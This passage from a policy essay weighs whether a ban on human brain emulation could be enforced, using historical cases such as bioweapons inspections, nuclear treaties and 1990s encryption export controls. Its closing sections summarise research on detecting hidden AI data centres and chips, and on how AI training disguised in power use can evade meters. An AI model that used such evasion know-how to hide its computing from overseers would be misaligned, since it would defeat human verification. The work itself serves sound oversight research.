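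Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the scale of the Soviet programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly because a public accusation might have weakened him at home. In January 1991 he allowed their experts to visit four sites, where they saw much that did not fit their hosts' claim that the research was defensive. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States the same year.

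Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to open sites to one another, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreigners never got into the main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Without inspections, either side can do little to convince the other.

Alibek later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too. When he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, he found them abandoned or converted to other work. So the lack of inspectors had both made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat and let its scientists go on thinking that the United States was cheating.

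### Why the plan for inspections failed

After the Cold War the convention's members tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another member suspected a breach. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put together a full draft of about 200 pages.

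The United States rejected the protocol that July. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheaters, who could hide their work in undeclared buildings or pass it off as medical research. They also argued that visits would expose the secrets of honest companies and of laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. Drug companies had lobbied hard over their trade secrets. Other governments also objected, and several wanted looser controls on exports of biological equipment in return for an agreement. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the formal talks never resumed.

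The American objection was partly sound. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can destroy its stock and grow it again, and measuring the stock on a particular day tells an inspector little. But inspectors can also measure the supplies used to grow microbes. In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq traced imports of nutrient for growing bacteria and found that the country had bought many tonnes more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in 1995 it admitted to having made biological weapons. However, those inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, because Iraq had accepted the inspections after losing a war.

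The protocol might also have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide. Officials would have had to declare many of its sites or explain to visitors why such large sites were undeclared. A small programme in a few rooms of a real vaccine factory would probably have escaped notice.

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily account of the talks, shows that delegates had settled 93.5% of the draft report by the end of their August 2026 meeting, counting wording agreed only informally. But no part is final until every member accepts the whole report. Iran and Russia have objected most often in recent sessions,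 while the United States questioned references to anything legally binding.

The draft would not create inspectors even if every country agreed to it. It proposes another working group to discuss verification, along with two new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation. The chairman warned that if the 2027 review conference only starts new processes, their results may have to wait until the next conference in 2032. He contrasted this pace with reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The current group's last session is due on December 7–11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, feared that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

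### How much credit inspection deserves

Inspectors have a mixed record of finding secret programmes, although the Soviet case makes inspection look indispensable. The table lists the main source of the first firm evidence in each of five cases.

| Secret programme | Treaty inspectors in the country | First firm evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological | None | Defector, 1989 |
| Iraq, nuclear | At declared sites | Unrestricted searches after the 1991 war |
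| North Korea, nuclear | From 1992 | Inspectors' samples, 1992 |
| Iran, enrichment plant at Natanz | At other sites | Exile group, 2002 |
| Libya, nuclear | At declared sites | Intelligence on Khan's network, by 2003 |

North Korea is the only case in which inspectors made the discovery during ordinary treaty inspections. Elsewhere they were useful mainly after somebody else had told them where to look. In Iran, for example, the exiles could name a site, but inspectors were needed to measure what was happening there over two decades. The table also leaves out any government that never started a programme because it expected inspectors to catch it. Nobody can count those governments, but inspection may have affected them most.

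Other explanations for nuclear restraint fit some countries better than inspection does. Many governments never wanted the bomb enough to build it. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that American intelligence analysts once thought West Germany and even Sweden likely to build one. Sweden had done serious research toward a weapon but had given it up by the time the NPT came into force. South Africa secretly built six weapons while outside the treaty. It dismantled them before joining in 1991, when the Soviet threat had faded and apartheid was ending. Inspectors helped confirm that the weapons were gone, but they had no part in the decision to dismantle them.

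West Germany's alliance with the United States, which promised to defend it and stationed nuclear weapons on its soil, better explains why it did not build a bomb. Japan has had a similar promise and has long had the technical means to build one. Recent events support this explanation. According to SIPRI, several European governments, including Germany's, have sought nuclear arrangements with France and Britain as they have lost confidence in American protection. They did so even though their treaty obligations and inspections had not changed.

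Protection also let the United States pressure its allies. South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States threatened to withdraw support they depended on for their security, and South Korea cancelled its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan stopped for a time, then resumed work and gave it up only in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist working for the CIA defected with evidence. Neither alliances nor inspections had been enough without the threats. Such threats are much less effective against a country like North Korea, which depends on China.

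The biological convention is the strongest reason not to give inspectors most of the credit. Nobody inspects its members, yet biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in this. Most countries seem to have kept the ban because they had little wish to break it. Armies had practical reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and might infect their own side, and public revulsion made governments reluctant to be seen with them.

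On this evidence, inspection matters most for the few governments that are tempted to cheat. It gives their neighbours early warning and allies or great powers evidence to act on. It also reassures honest governments that their rivals are not secretly arming, as it did when Argentina and Brazil abandoned competing nuclear programmes and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other. It does little to stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences of being caught.

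### A scan is harder to police than a stockpile

A treaty on emulation would work only as well as inspectors could count what it restricted, mostly the machines and tissue needed to scan a whole human brain. If expansion microscopy let laboratories scan brains with common instruments, the treaty would in practice resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, even if its text provided for inspections.

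Each mistake by inspectors would also matter more with scanning than with fissile material. Every nuclear warhead needs its own material, so North Korea had to run its plants for years to build about 60. A country that hid a little plutonium would gain only a weapon or two, but a country that hid one brain scan, and had a functional model, could make any number of emulations from it. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the world's scanning capacity could therefore still fail if one such scan were made with the rest.

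Whether governments would cheat would depend on how valuable they thought emulation was. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons that it had sponsored, even though its rivals considered such weapons of limited use. A government would have a much stronger motive to cheat if it expected thousands of copies of its best weapons designer to decide the next war.

Most governments would probably obey a ban on emulation even without inspection, as most obey the Biological Weapons Convention. The difficult cases would be the few with both the money and a military reason to try. While a scan costs $100 billion, these are mainly the United States and China, which are also the countries least vulnerable to threats from others. Each can veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

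## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Once somebody had scanned a brain and built an emulation from it, a ban would have to stop people from copying and running software. Inspectors can't count the copies of a file the way they can weigh uranium. Until 2000, the United States tried to restrict another kind of software, strong encryption, by controlling its export. Programs still leaked abroad, but the controls helped keep strong encryption out of ordinary products for years.

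### Why encryption was a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try. After the Second World War, almost everyone who bought encryption equipment was a government or an army, so American officials classed all of it as a munition (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised them on the munitions list and had an interest in keeping other countries' messages readable.

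An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each customer, and getting one could take months. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

Encryption became useful to civilians in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on such research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily show their papers to the agency. Officials then found they could use export law to influence what companies built. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Developing a separate, weaker version for export was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore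 sold weak encryption at home as well.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to approve exports quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The table shows how little protection keys of that length gave against a machine built in 1998 that could test 88 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When products could be exported |
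|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about 12 seconds | Quick approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 9.5 days | From 1997 with conditions, from September 1998 without most of them |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years | From January 2000 for most retail products |

In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. Diffie and Landau argue that even encryption this weak would have seriously hampered the NSA if a few percent of the world's messages had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Weak encryption used by millions of people was therefore harder for the agency to tolerate than unbreakable encryption used by a few.

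### PGP and the Clipper chip

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a clause to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The clause failed, but it alarmed Philip Zimmermann, a programmer who was writing an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). In a court declaration published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, he said he had given the program away so that it would spread widely before encryption became illegal. Someone with an unpublished functional model of the brain might likewise release it in response to a bill against emulation.

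PGP appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, in June 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition for three years. In January 1996, his lawyer published a prosecutor's letter saying that the government would not charge him (Dubois 1996, *News Release*). Zimmermann later credited the investigation with making the program more popular (Zimmermann 2001, *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*).

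In April 1993 the White House proposed a different solution, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong 80-bit key while the government kept a copy of every key. Two agencies would each hold half of each copy and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many devices containing it that manufacturers would adopt it as a standard.

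*Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history from the think tank New America by Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Critics did not trust the government with the keys. Companies disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government could read. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption and disable the government's access. Each call carried a data field that investigators used to find the key. The chip checked this field with a 16-bit code, so a user who tried about 65,000 false fields could expect one to pass.

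By January 1995 an industry analyst was calling the Clipper chip dead. The administration spent several more years promoting encryption software for which private companies would hold the keys. It offered to let firms export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop such systems, then dropped the requirement in September 1998. The European Commission had rejected the approach in 1997.

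### Source code as a book

American officials treated the same program differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) printed in it, and a floppy disk containing that code. The State Department said he could export the book freely but would need a licence for the disk. Karn sued and lost in 1996.

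Zimmermann's supporters used the exemption for books on a much larger scale. In March 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. The printed code for version 5.0 filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Activists carried the books to Norway in 1997 and scanned them. Antonomasia (1997) told a cryptography mailing list, in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, that about 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors until the program worked.

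All this work was needed only to make the export legal. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* notes that the code had already appeared on a Dutch website, with no claim that it had been exported from the United States legally.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the export rules were absurd because they restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short string from which nobody can recover the original. To make his point, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turns a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code took up less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, although it later relented on the paper.

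Bernstein sued, and on May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The rules lacked the necessary safeguards because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, applications that went to the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

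The government argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a machine. The majority rejected the argument that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove code's protection as speech. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs, and they left open the possibility that some licensing schemes would be constitutional.

That limited victory was brief. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and its order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. The government issued new export rules before the rehearing took place.

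### The machine that broke the standard

Officials had long encouraged companies to use the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a system with a 56-bit key that the government adopted in 1977. They said that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. To disprove this, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. It took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. In July 1998 it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days.

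Two months later the government allowed much freer export of 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit products, which cost them little more. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers broke another DES message in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

EFF published the machine's complete design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules.

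### Why the government gave up

On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would lift most of the controls. Under the rules that followed on January 14, 2000, the government no longer restricted exports of most encryption products sold to the public by key length.

The free copying of encryption software does little to explain when the government relaxed its export controls. PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, but the government kept the controls for another eight years. Copying did make the controls look increasingly pointless, especially as open-source software spread. Officials could threaten a company that sold a finished product, but they had little power over loose groups of programmers in many countries. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

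Foreign suppliers further weakened the case for the controls. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, the products were comparable in quality to American ones. The United States needed other governments to restrict those companies too. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to keep restrictions on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, but each member applied the list as it saw fit. European governments then learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network that many suspected was used for commercial spying, and they wanted strong encryption for protection against it. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on exports among its members and close trading partners, and the United States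 adopted similar rules within weeks.

Commercial demand was probably the main reason the government loosened the controls. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected that they would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests a rough guess, but legislators took it seriously. A bill to lift the controls gained 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, and by 1999 it had passed all five committees responsible for it. Gore also wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau think the administration changed the rules itself so that Congress would not take away its power to set them.

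Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the controls with helping to start the internet economy. Bernstein disagrees on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), pointing out that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. If he is right, the industry grew under the controls and then became strong enough to get them removed, as the window argument predicts an emulation industry would.

The contribution of the free-speech rulings is harder to judge. Karn lost, and Bernstein's victory in the appeals court lasted less than five months. Still, the government risked a Supreme Court decision that would have permanently limited its power over source code. The new rules removed that risk by letting people post open-source encryption code online if they notified the Commerce Department.

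### How much the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, conclude that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Few civilians wanted encryption for much of that time, so the 1990s are a better test. Most American firms still obeyed in that decade and sold weakened products to foreign customers. One exception was C2Net, which hired programmers abroad to write its software there, according to Financial Cryptography (2008). A determined person could download PGP, but few people did, and most relied on whatever encryption came with the products they bought. The law could influence those products because the companies that made them had offices, profits and lawyers.

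Some of the delay had other causes. Diffie and Landau also blame the expense of building encryption into communication systems and the difficulty of doing it well. Ten years after releasing PGP, Zimmermann wrote that PGP was still almost the only way anyone encrypted email. Apple and Google did not announce default encryption for their phones until 2014, long after the controls had ended.

The weakened encryption still caused security problems in 2015, when researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced modern software to fall back on the short keys of the 1990s. Programmers had left the export option in browsers and servers, where attackers could use it to steal passwords.

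Some controls remained after the relaxation. Companies still had to submit retail products for a single government review before exporting them, but could go ahead if they received no reply within 30 days. Sales to foreign governments and products meant to protect large communications networks faced closer scrutiny, and exports to countries under sanctions remained restricted. Around 2001, the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reported that encryption classed as a defence article still fell under the stricter arms-export law.

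### From encryption to emulation

Until brain scanning becomes cheap, a government trying to prevent emulation would have one advantage that the NSA lacked, because most foreign groups could get a human emulation only by copying someone else's. Bernstein, by contrast, needed only a computer to write Snuffle, and programmers in dozens of countries could have written something equivalent.

A working emulation could be copied, though with some difficulty. At 3,000 characters to a page, the 6,000 printed pages of PGP come to about 18 megabytes. A human emulation of 1 to 3 petabytes would be more than 50 million times as large, so activists could not carry it abroad in books. Sending a copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take three to nine months, but a thief with physical access could carry it out on hard drives. Strong encryption, now freely available, would prevent customs officers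 from reading the drives.

Brain emulations differ most from PGP in the hardware needed to run them. PGP 2.0 ran on home computers such as the Commodore Amiga. Until computing becomes much cheaper, a thief would have to own or rent a large data centre to run a human emulation, and a government could require the data centre's operator to report such work. That safeguard would offer little protection for animal emulations, since the chips for a mouse-scale model would cost only about $40 an hour to rent. A stolen mouse emulation could spread among hobbyists much as PGP did.

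Published knowledge would be the hardest part to restrict, at least in the United States. Researchers will describe the functional model in papers and source code, and a law requiring a licence to publish them would face the objections Bernstein raised. The withdrawn opinion in his case binds no court, but another court could adopt its reasoning. The finished emulation is more like object code, because no one could read petabytes of synaptic settings as an argument or an idea, so courts might allow a ban on distributing it. Congress could also ban running emulations, which would not restrict what scientists write.

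The encryption controls could allow some leaks and still serve the NSA's purpose, which was to keep strong encryption out of common use. A ban on emulation might similarly keep law-abiding companies from replacing workers with copies of a stolen emulation. But a single leaked copy would be enough for someone to mistreat the emulation.

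## What the cases imply for a ban on emulation

The encryption controls show that a ban can fail in one way and work in another. The table compares emulation with seven other technologies that governments have banned or restricted, or tried to. "Cost of a breach" is what someone would have to spend to break the rules once.

| Case | Rule came before or after the technology worked | Demand | Cost of a breach | Chokepoint | Detection | Can the product be copied? | Penalty | Outcome so far |
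|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French limits on brain imaging | After | Modest | Price of a scan | None | Hard | Images can | None specific | In force since 2011, no known enforcement |
| Reproductive cloning | Before, for humans | Weak | Dozens of embryos and about ten surrogates | Skilled fertility doctors | Hard | No | Up to 30 years in prison, none in some countries | No confirmed breach |
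| Heritable genome editing | Mostly before | Moderate and growing | Possibly a few thousand dollars | Almost none | Hard | No | From none to prison | One known breach, three children |
| Mirror bacteria | Before | Weak | About $500 million | Mirror genes and proteins | Untested | Yes, they would multiply | Loss of American research grants | Nobody known to be trying |
| Nuclear weapons | After | Strong in a few states | Large industrial plants | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Fairly good with inspectors | No | Sanctions, sometimes attack | Nine nuclear states |
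| Biological weapons | After | Weak in most states | Far less than nuclear | None | Very hard | Yes, microbes multiply | None automatic | Huge Soviet breach, few others known |
| Encryption exports | After | Strong | A home computer | Companies selling finished products | Easy, but too late | Yes, freely | Prosecution | Leaked in 1991, mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Human emulation | Would come before | Unknown | $4 billion to over $100 billion | Microscopes, staff and chips | Good now, worse later | Yes | None yet | No ban |

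### Which features go with lasting bans

Seven cases are too few for statistics, but weak demand is associated with lasting bans more consistently than any other factor in the table. Hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and most armies had little use for biological weapons. Encryption had millions of potential customers and an industry that wanted to serve them, and its controls ended sooner after civilian demand appeared than those in any other case. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Some governments wanted them badly, yet the treaty has lasted since 1970, helped by a chokepoint and by American protection for countries that might otherwise have built them.

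Copying does more to weaken a ban than to shorten its time in law. The United States kept its encryption controls for more than eight years after the program PGP had leaked abroad, but nobody could recall the copies. A ban on emulation would have the same weakness, because an emulation is also software that can be copied.

The cost of breaking a ban predicts poorly whether anyone will break it. Embryo editing became cheap around 2012 and only one team is known to have broken the ban on it, while North Korea, a poor country, paid for a nuclear programme. In these cases cost limited who could break a ban, but had little bearing on whether anyone would want to. That weakens the window argument, which treats falling cost as the main threat.

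Severe penalties don't explain much either. Nobody is known to have cloned a child, even in American states with no law against it, and the threat of prosecution did not stop PGP from spreading abroad. The best evidence that penalties matter is that the only known gene-edited children were born in China when its ban carried no criminal penalty, but one case is not enough to show that they do.

Early bans have been broken least often, but this may be due to the difficulty of the work rather than the bans. Cloning, embryo editing and mirror bacteria are the three technologies in the table that nobody can yet use well. Early laws can also save legislators from having to act in a hurry, a more modest advantage but one that is easier to demonstrate. Broad laws from the 1990s, for example, already covered CRISPR when it arrived.

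Chokepoints and inspectors matter most when somebody is strongly tempted to break a ban. The bans on embryo editing have mostly held with almost no chokepoint and no international inspectors. The two weapons treaties faced governments determined to break them, and the treaty with a chokepoint at least gave outsiders something to measure.

### Wider studies of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from technologies. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so doubt about the law can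 evidently deter people even without a ban.

Maas has said elsewhere that his survey contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. Some of his explanations are questionable. For example, he says that electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had poor batteries for most of the twentieth century, so cases like this may show only that the technology was not ready.

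He identifies features that seem to have helped countries or institutions hold back on their own:

- The route to the technology was long, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell on the way.
- A single institution controlled the work.
- The public disliked the idea.

The route to emulation is clearly long and uncertain. It is less clear whether there are profitable products along the way, but investors have put $500 million into Flourish in the hope that brain data will improve AI. No single institution controls the field, and few members of the public have had reason to form an opinion about it.

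In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Human genetic engineering is on a longer list of plausible cases that the group has not examined.

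Geoengineering is the most useful of the three cases for emulation, because its price is similar to the low estimate for a human brain scan. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could halt global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. No large country does this, although the benefits to one would be worth at least tens of billions a year. Most climate scientists oppose even research on it, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. So a profession can hold back an affordable technology even when no law prohibits it.

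That kind of restraint can also disappear quickly. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa recounts how the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and how the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold two years later. Emulation is a much smaller field, so a few prominent researchers could impose or break a taboo.

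Korzekwa also found that limits on using a technology slow its development. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, and builders lost the chance to learn from it. A ban on human brain scans would slow development less, because laboratories would still improve their methods on mice.

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three cases, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that governments find it much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading. Inventors need money, skilled colleagues and stable institutions, which tend to be concentrated in a few places, whereas people copying an invention already know it works and can often get the design. This favours banning emulation before anyone has achieved it. Heninger's evidence mostly concerns worldwide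 pauses of about 50 years, so it is weak evidence about a ban meant to be permanent.

### Bans on things nobody wanted

A ban on something nobody wants will look successful. Such bans are also the easiest to pass, because nobody lobbies against them. A list of existing bans will therefore include many that have never been tested by strong demand.

Suppose, for illustration, that two teams seriously wanted to clone a child, and that each would have had a 5% chance of a live birth without a ban. The chance that both would fail without a ban is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With a perfect ban, it is 100%. These chances are so close that the absence of a cloned child is very weak evidence that bans work. If a hundred teams had wanted to try, the chance that all would fail without a ban would be under 1%, and the absence of a cloned child would be strong evidence that bans work.

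The AI Impacts project tries to avoid this problem by looking only for cases of real temptation, but temptation is hard to establish. Society would have gained enormously from faster Covid vaccines, yet the companies making them might have captured little of that gain. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance is this uncertainty about who stood to benefit.

Other errors make restraint look rarer or more common than it is. Maas points out that everyone remembers the weapons that armies built, while proposals that governments quietly dropped get little attention. Secret breaches make restraint look more common. In 1985, anyone who judged the Biological Weapons Convention by public evidence might have called it a success, even though tens of thousands of people were working for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nobody knows how large these errors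 are, so we can't assume they cancel out.

The cases in which people are known to have wanted the technology deserve the most weight, and they are less reassuring than the full table. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept the consequences got them, and programmers who wanted to spread encryption did so. If few people turn out to want emulation, almost any ban will work, but a government writing one now has to plan for the possibility that many people, or one powerful state, will want emulation badly.

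### Where in the process a ban could work

Brain preservation is the wrong stage to ban. It needs little more than chemicals and a trained technician, so inspectors would struggle to find it. A broad ban would also affect brain banks, which supply fixed tissue for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. And for someone who hopes to be emulated, losing the chance of preservation is irreversible.

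Scanning is the best stage to restrict, because inspectors can look for the tissue and machines, and a limit on the volume imaged at synaptic resolution would do little harm to medicine. A legislature could set that limit at one cubic centimetre of any one person's brain, which is a thousand times the largest human sample imaged so far and less than a thousandth of a brain. The limit would prevent some worthwhile work, such as a complete map of one human hippocampus, a structure important for memory that occupies about three cubic centimetres on each side of the brain. A regulator could grant exceptions for such work.

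The limit would have to apply to each brain rather than each laboratory. Otherwise a thousand or so laboratories could each scan a legal piece of the same brain and pool the results. Brain banks would need to record where each person's tissue went, but a state running its own programme could falsify the records.

Governments would have much less to control in reconstruction. Tracing human neurons takes much the same software as tracing mouse neurons, so a ban on the tools would cripple connectomics in animals. A company could also rent computers for the work and describe it as image processing.

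Modelling is even harder to restrict, because it relies on published animal experiments, and restricting it would do the most medical harm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to use accurate brain models to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric conditions faster and more cheaply than in living patients. They also describe "detail-first" work in worms, fish and flies, which would identify the biological features an emulation must include. Those experiments would bring human emulation closer, but most are also ordinary neuroscience.

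Running a human emulation also requires a lot of equipment, and a ban at this stage need not affect medicine much. It would have to exempt large simulations with invented wiring, like the one at Fudan University, because they do not copy anyone's brain. Builders could evade the ban by renting chips abroad or by running the emulation slowly on cheaper machines.

### How hard a secret scan would be to hide

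A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If a project using expansion microscopy cut it into blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block took an hour and a half to handle, the handling would take 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Extra rounds of staining would add to those hours. The imaging would also take 16,000 microscope-years, according to the unproven light-sheet estimate.

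A project needing *W* microscope-years and lasting *T* years requires *W*/*T* microscopes. The table applies that to the present estimate and to faster instruments.

| Speed of each microscope | Microscopes for a one-year scan | Microscopes for a ten-year scan |
|---|---|---|
| As in the estimate | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 times faster | 1,600 | 160 |
| 100 times faster | 160 | 16 |
| 1,000 times faster | 16 | 1 or 2 |

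Suppliers of lenses and cameras would notice an order for 16,000 microscopes, but if microscopes became a thousand times faster, 16 would be enough, and those would fit in an ordinary university laboratory. That improvement would take about 31 years if microscope speed doubled every 3.1 years, the same rate at which costs halve in the cost trend.

Sixteen faster microscopes would still need 1,000 people to prepare a year's worth of tissue, unless robots did the work. A treaty that counted only microscopes could miss the best remaining evidence, so inspectors should also look for unusual numbers of tissue technicians or the robots that replace them. If automation also cut the labour a thousandfold, one person could run the project.

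Storing the images would also leave evidence, because even after compression a human scan would fill some 530,000 to 730,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A careful team could avoid buying the drives by tracing the neurons as the images arrived and then deleting the images, but it could never go back to them to correct a mistake.

A large staff also doesn't guarantee discovery. The Soviet biological programme had up to 60,000 workers, who could not easily leave or talk, and it kept its scale secret for years. A state that took ten years to scan a brain would need only 1,600 microscopes and about 100 technicians, or 40 microscopes and two or three technicians at each of 40 institutes. Outsiders would probably learn of the project only from someone inside, so protecting whistleblowers might do more to expose it than adding another hundred inspectors.

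### How hard it would be to hide the computers

A human emulation running at full speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips. Researchers who want to limit advanced AI have studied how to find computers on this scale. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre would have to be for monitors to probably miss it.

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A human emulation is therefore just large enough to find from above, if its owner doesn't try to hide it.

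Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that operators could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 25 to 100 human emulations. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

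Searching for buildings will also become less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward, partly because the work a chip does per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs 10 megawatts today would need one megawatt in about five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still help if developers spread their computing over many small sites.

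These methods would need adjusting for emulation because they mostly measure how fast chips calculate, while an emulation is limited mainly by memory. A builder willing to run the model slowly could keep it in ordinary server memory. If each server held two terabytes and drew one kilowatt, 500 to 1,500 servers could hold the whole model and would draw at most about 1.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors out of their analysis, so these machines might not count at all under a treaty modelled on current proposals.

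A builder might prefer to hide the emulation inside a declared data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can reveal AI training disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. The best evasion it found worked in about one run in seven and needed 93% more computing. Like AI training, an emulation would have to keep thousands of chips in step, so it might leave a recognisable pattern in the data centre's power use, but that would need testing.

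A strict treaty on AI could cover much of this without mentioning brains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A human emulation at full speed would need at least 600 times that much computing power, and a mouse-scale one would slightly exceed the limit, at about 20 chips. The treaty would still need a rule for what inspectors should do if they found an emulation at a monitored site.

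### What remains enforceable after a leak

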